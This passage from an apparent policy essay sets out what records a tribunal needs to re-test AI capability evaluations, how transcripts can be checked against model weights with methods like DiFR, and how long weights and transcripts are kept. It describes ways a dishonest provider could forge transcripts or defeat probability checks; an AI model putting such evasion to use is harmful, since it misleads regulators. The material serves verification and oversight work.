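Several proposals would require parts of the record a tribunal would need. Bisconti and Galisai suggest standards could require tamper-proof logs with synchronised clocks, covering inputs, outputs, the model's version, the data it used and every tool call. They also want developers to declare which components are nondeterministic, so laboratories know what variation to expect. Vishwarupe and colleagues want authors to state how later changes to the model, or different elicitation choices, might affect a safety claim.

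A re-test needs a somewhat longer list:

| Record | Why the other side needs it |
|---|---|
| A hash of the model's weights, or the exact version name if the tester has no access to the weights | To confirm that both sides tested the same model |
| Temperature, other sampling settings, seeds and system prompt | To repeat individual attempts |
| Inference engine, number format, hardware, and batch and cache settings | To explain or reproduce rounding differences |
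| Code for the scaffold, harness and grader | To run new attempts and regrade old ones |
| Limits on tokens, time and tool calls | To see whether the test cut attempts short |
| Full transcripts and saved work for every attempt | To count successes and look for leaks or cheating |
| The probability of each token the model chose | To check that the transcript fits the model |
| A snapshot of the task environment, with logs from the target machines | To restore the task and confirm what the tools returned |

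Changing even one weight changes the hash. A regulator that tests through a public service cannot compute the hash, so it would have to ask the developer for it.

Environment snapshots are hardest to make for tasks that use the internet, because nobody can restore the web to an earlier state. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a partial solution from Anthropic, which replaced the live web in one evaluation with a fixed index of about 100,000 documents that people had checked.

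The storage required is a weak reason not to keep all this. If each of fifty attempts used 100 million tokens, AISI's limit on The Last Ones, recording a four-byte probability for every token would take 20 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Snapshots of large simulated networks would take more.

The Code requires much less. A developer has to give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, along with any transcripts that materially affect the understanding of a risk. The Office can ask for more. If the developer in the invented case sent five of its fifty attempts, chosen at random, there would be an 81% chance that neither success was among them. Five samples can give an outsider an idea of how the test works, but they are too few to check a success rate.

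### Checking a transcript without running the test again

Re-running a test adds evidence about how often the model succeeds, while checking a transcript shows only whether the earlier attempt is consistent with the model said to have produced it.

An ordinary server will probably not reproduce the recorded text word for word. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by feeding the model the whole recorded text and computing, at each position, how it would score the next token given the recorded words before it. A rounding error at one position then can't change the text on which later scores are based. The check is also faster than generating the text, because a GPU can process all the positions in parallel.

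If the expert has the seed, the comparison can be very strict. Many inference engines choose a token by adding a random number, multiplied by the temperature, to each token's score and taking the highest total. Suppose the temperature is 1, three tokens have scores of 5.0, 4.9 and 3.0, and the seed gives them random numbers of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0. The totals are 5.2, 5.3 and 4.0, so the expert's copy of the model picks the second token. Rounding may explain a transcript that contains the first token, whose total is only 0.1 lower, but is unlikely to explain one that contains the third, whose total is 1.3 lower.

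Karvonen and colleagues set their tolerance by running the same models honestly on different GPUs and measuring the differences. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly. They then looked for transcripts whose average difference was larger than in the honest runs. With about 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly detect a model whose weights had been compressed to four bits. Subtler changes took thousands of tokens to detect, and some were hard to distinguish from honest variation when the hardware differed. The tests covered three open models of 8 to 30 billion parameters.

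Even this tolerance depends on a judgement about what counts as honest. Karvonen and colleagues left an alternative inference program out of their main calibration because, with one of the three models, it produced differences about as large as those from a deliberate change in precision. A tribunal would need to decide which programs are acceptable before anyone checks the transcript.

Without the seed, an expert can still check how probable the recorded tokens were, but this is weaker evidence. To detect some faults, the check needs roughly five to ten times as much text, and a dishonest provider can defeat it by adjusting the temperature.

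Matching probabilities do not prove that the model wrote the text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that someone could write any text, run the model over it and record values that match perfectly. A forged success might still stand out because it would contain commands the model was very unlikely to choose. Letting the opposing party control the seeds would give stronger protection, because it would leave only a few plausible choices for each token.

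The check also does not verify the recorded tool outputs. A forger could make a practice server appear to return a password, let the real model respond, and obtain a transcript that passes. The record should therefore include separate logs from the target machines.

All these checks require the weights, which makes them difficult when the model is secret. An independent expert could run them inside the developer's secure facility, using transcripts that the developer cannot copy. Cryptographic proofs might eventually make this unnecessary, since anyone can check one of Solberg's proofs without the weights. For now the method has serious limits:

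- Producing a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating the text.
- The developer has to serve the whole-number version of the model, whose preferred token matched that of the ordinary version at only 86.3% of positions in one test.
- About 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model's weights. In pieces of 4,096 tokens, a single attempt of 100 million tokens would need more proofs than that.

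Solberg also describes FlashProve, an Anthropic system that keeps the weights secret. It does not check random sampling, and it works on windows of 1,024 tokens, so it is not yet suited to long agent transcripts either.

### When the developer retires the model

Developers that follow the Code must keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including the results, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. The Code does not explicitly require them to keep the full transcripts, the test environment or the weights for that long. Its security rules require a developer to protect a model's weights until it publishes or securely deletes them, so deleting an old model ends an expensive duty.

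If a dispute arose in year eight, a tribunal might have a good description of the test but no model to run. An expert could still read any surviving transcripts and regrade the saved work, which might be enough for an existence claim. But nobody could make new attempts, check token probabilities or find out whether a better scaffold would have raised the score. A successor model would be a poor substitute, since even two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview performed differently.

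Storing the weights is easy, since a model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes in a 16-bit format. The greater burdens are guarding the weights against theft and maintaining hardware and software that can still run them. A rule could limit those burdens by letting the developer keep one encrypted copy offline, after giving the regulator its hash, and delete it once the time for bringing a case has passed.

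Until such a rule exists, a regulator that expects a dispute should ask for a preservation order before it announces its result. The order should cover the model weights, the serving software and the developer's transcripts, and the regulator should have to preserve its own test to the same standard. If the developer deletes the model after receiving the order, the tribunal would have good reason to give less weight to the developer's objections that can no longer be tested.
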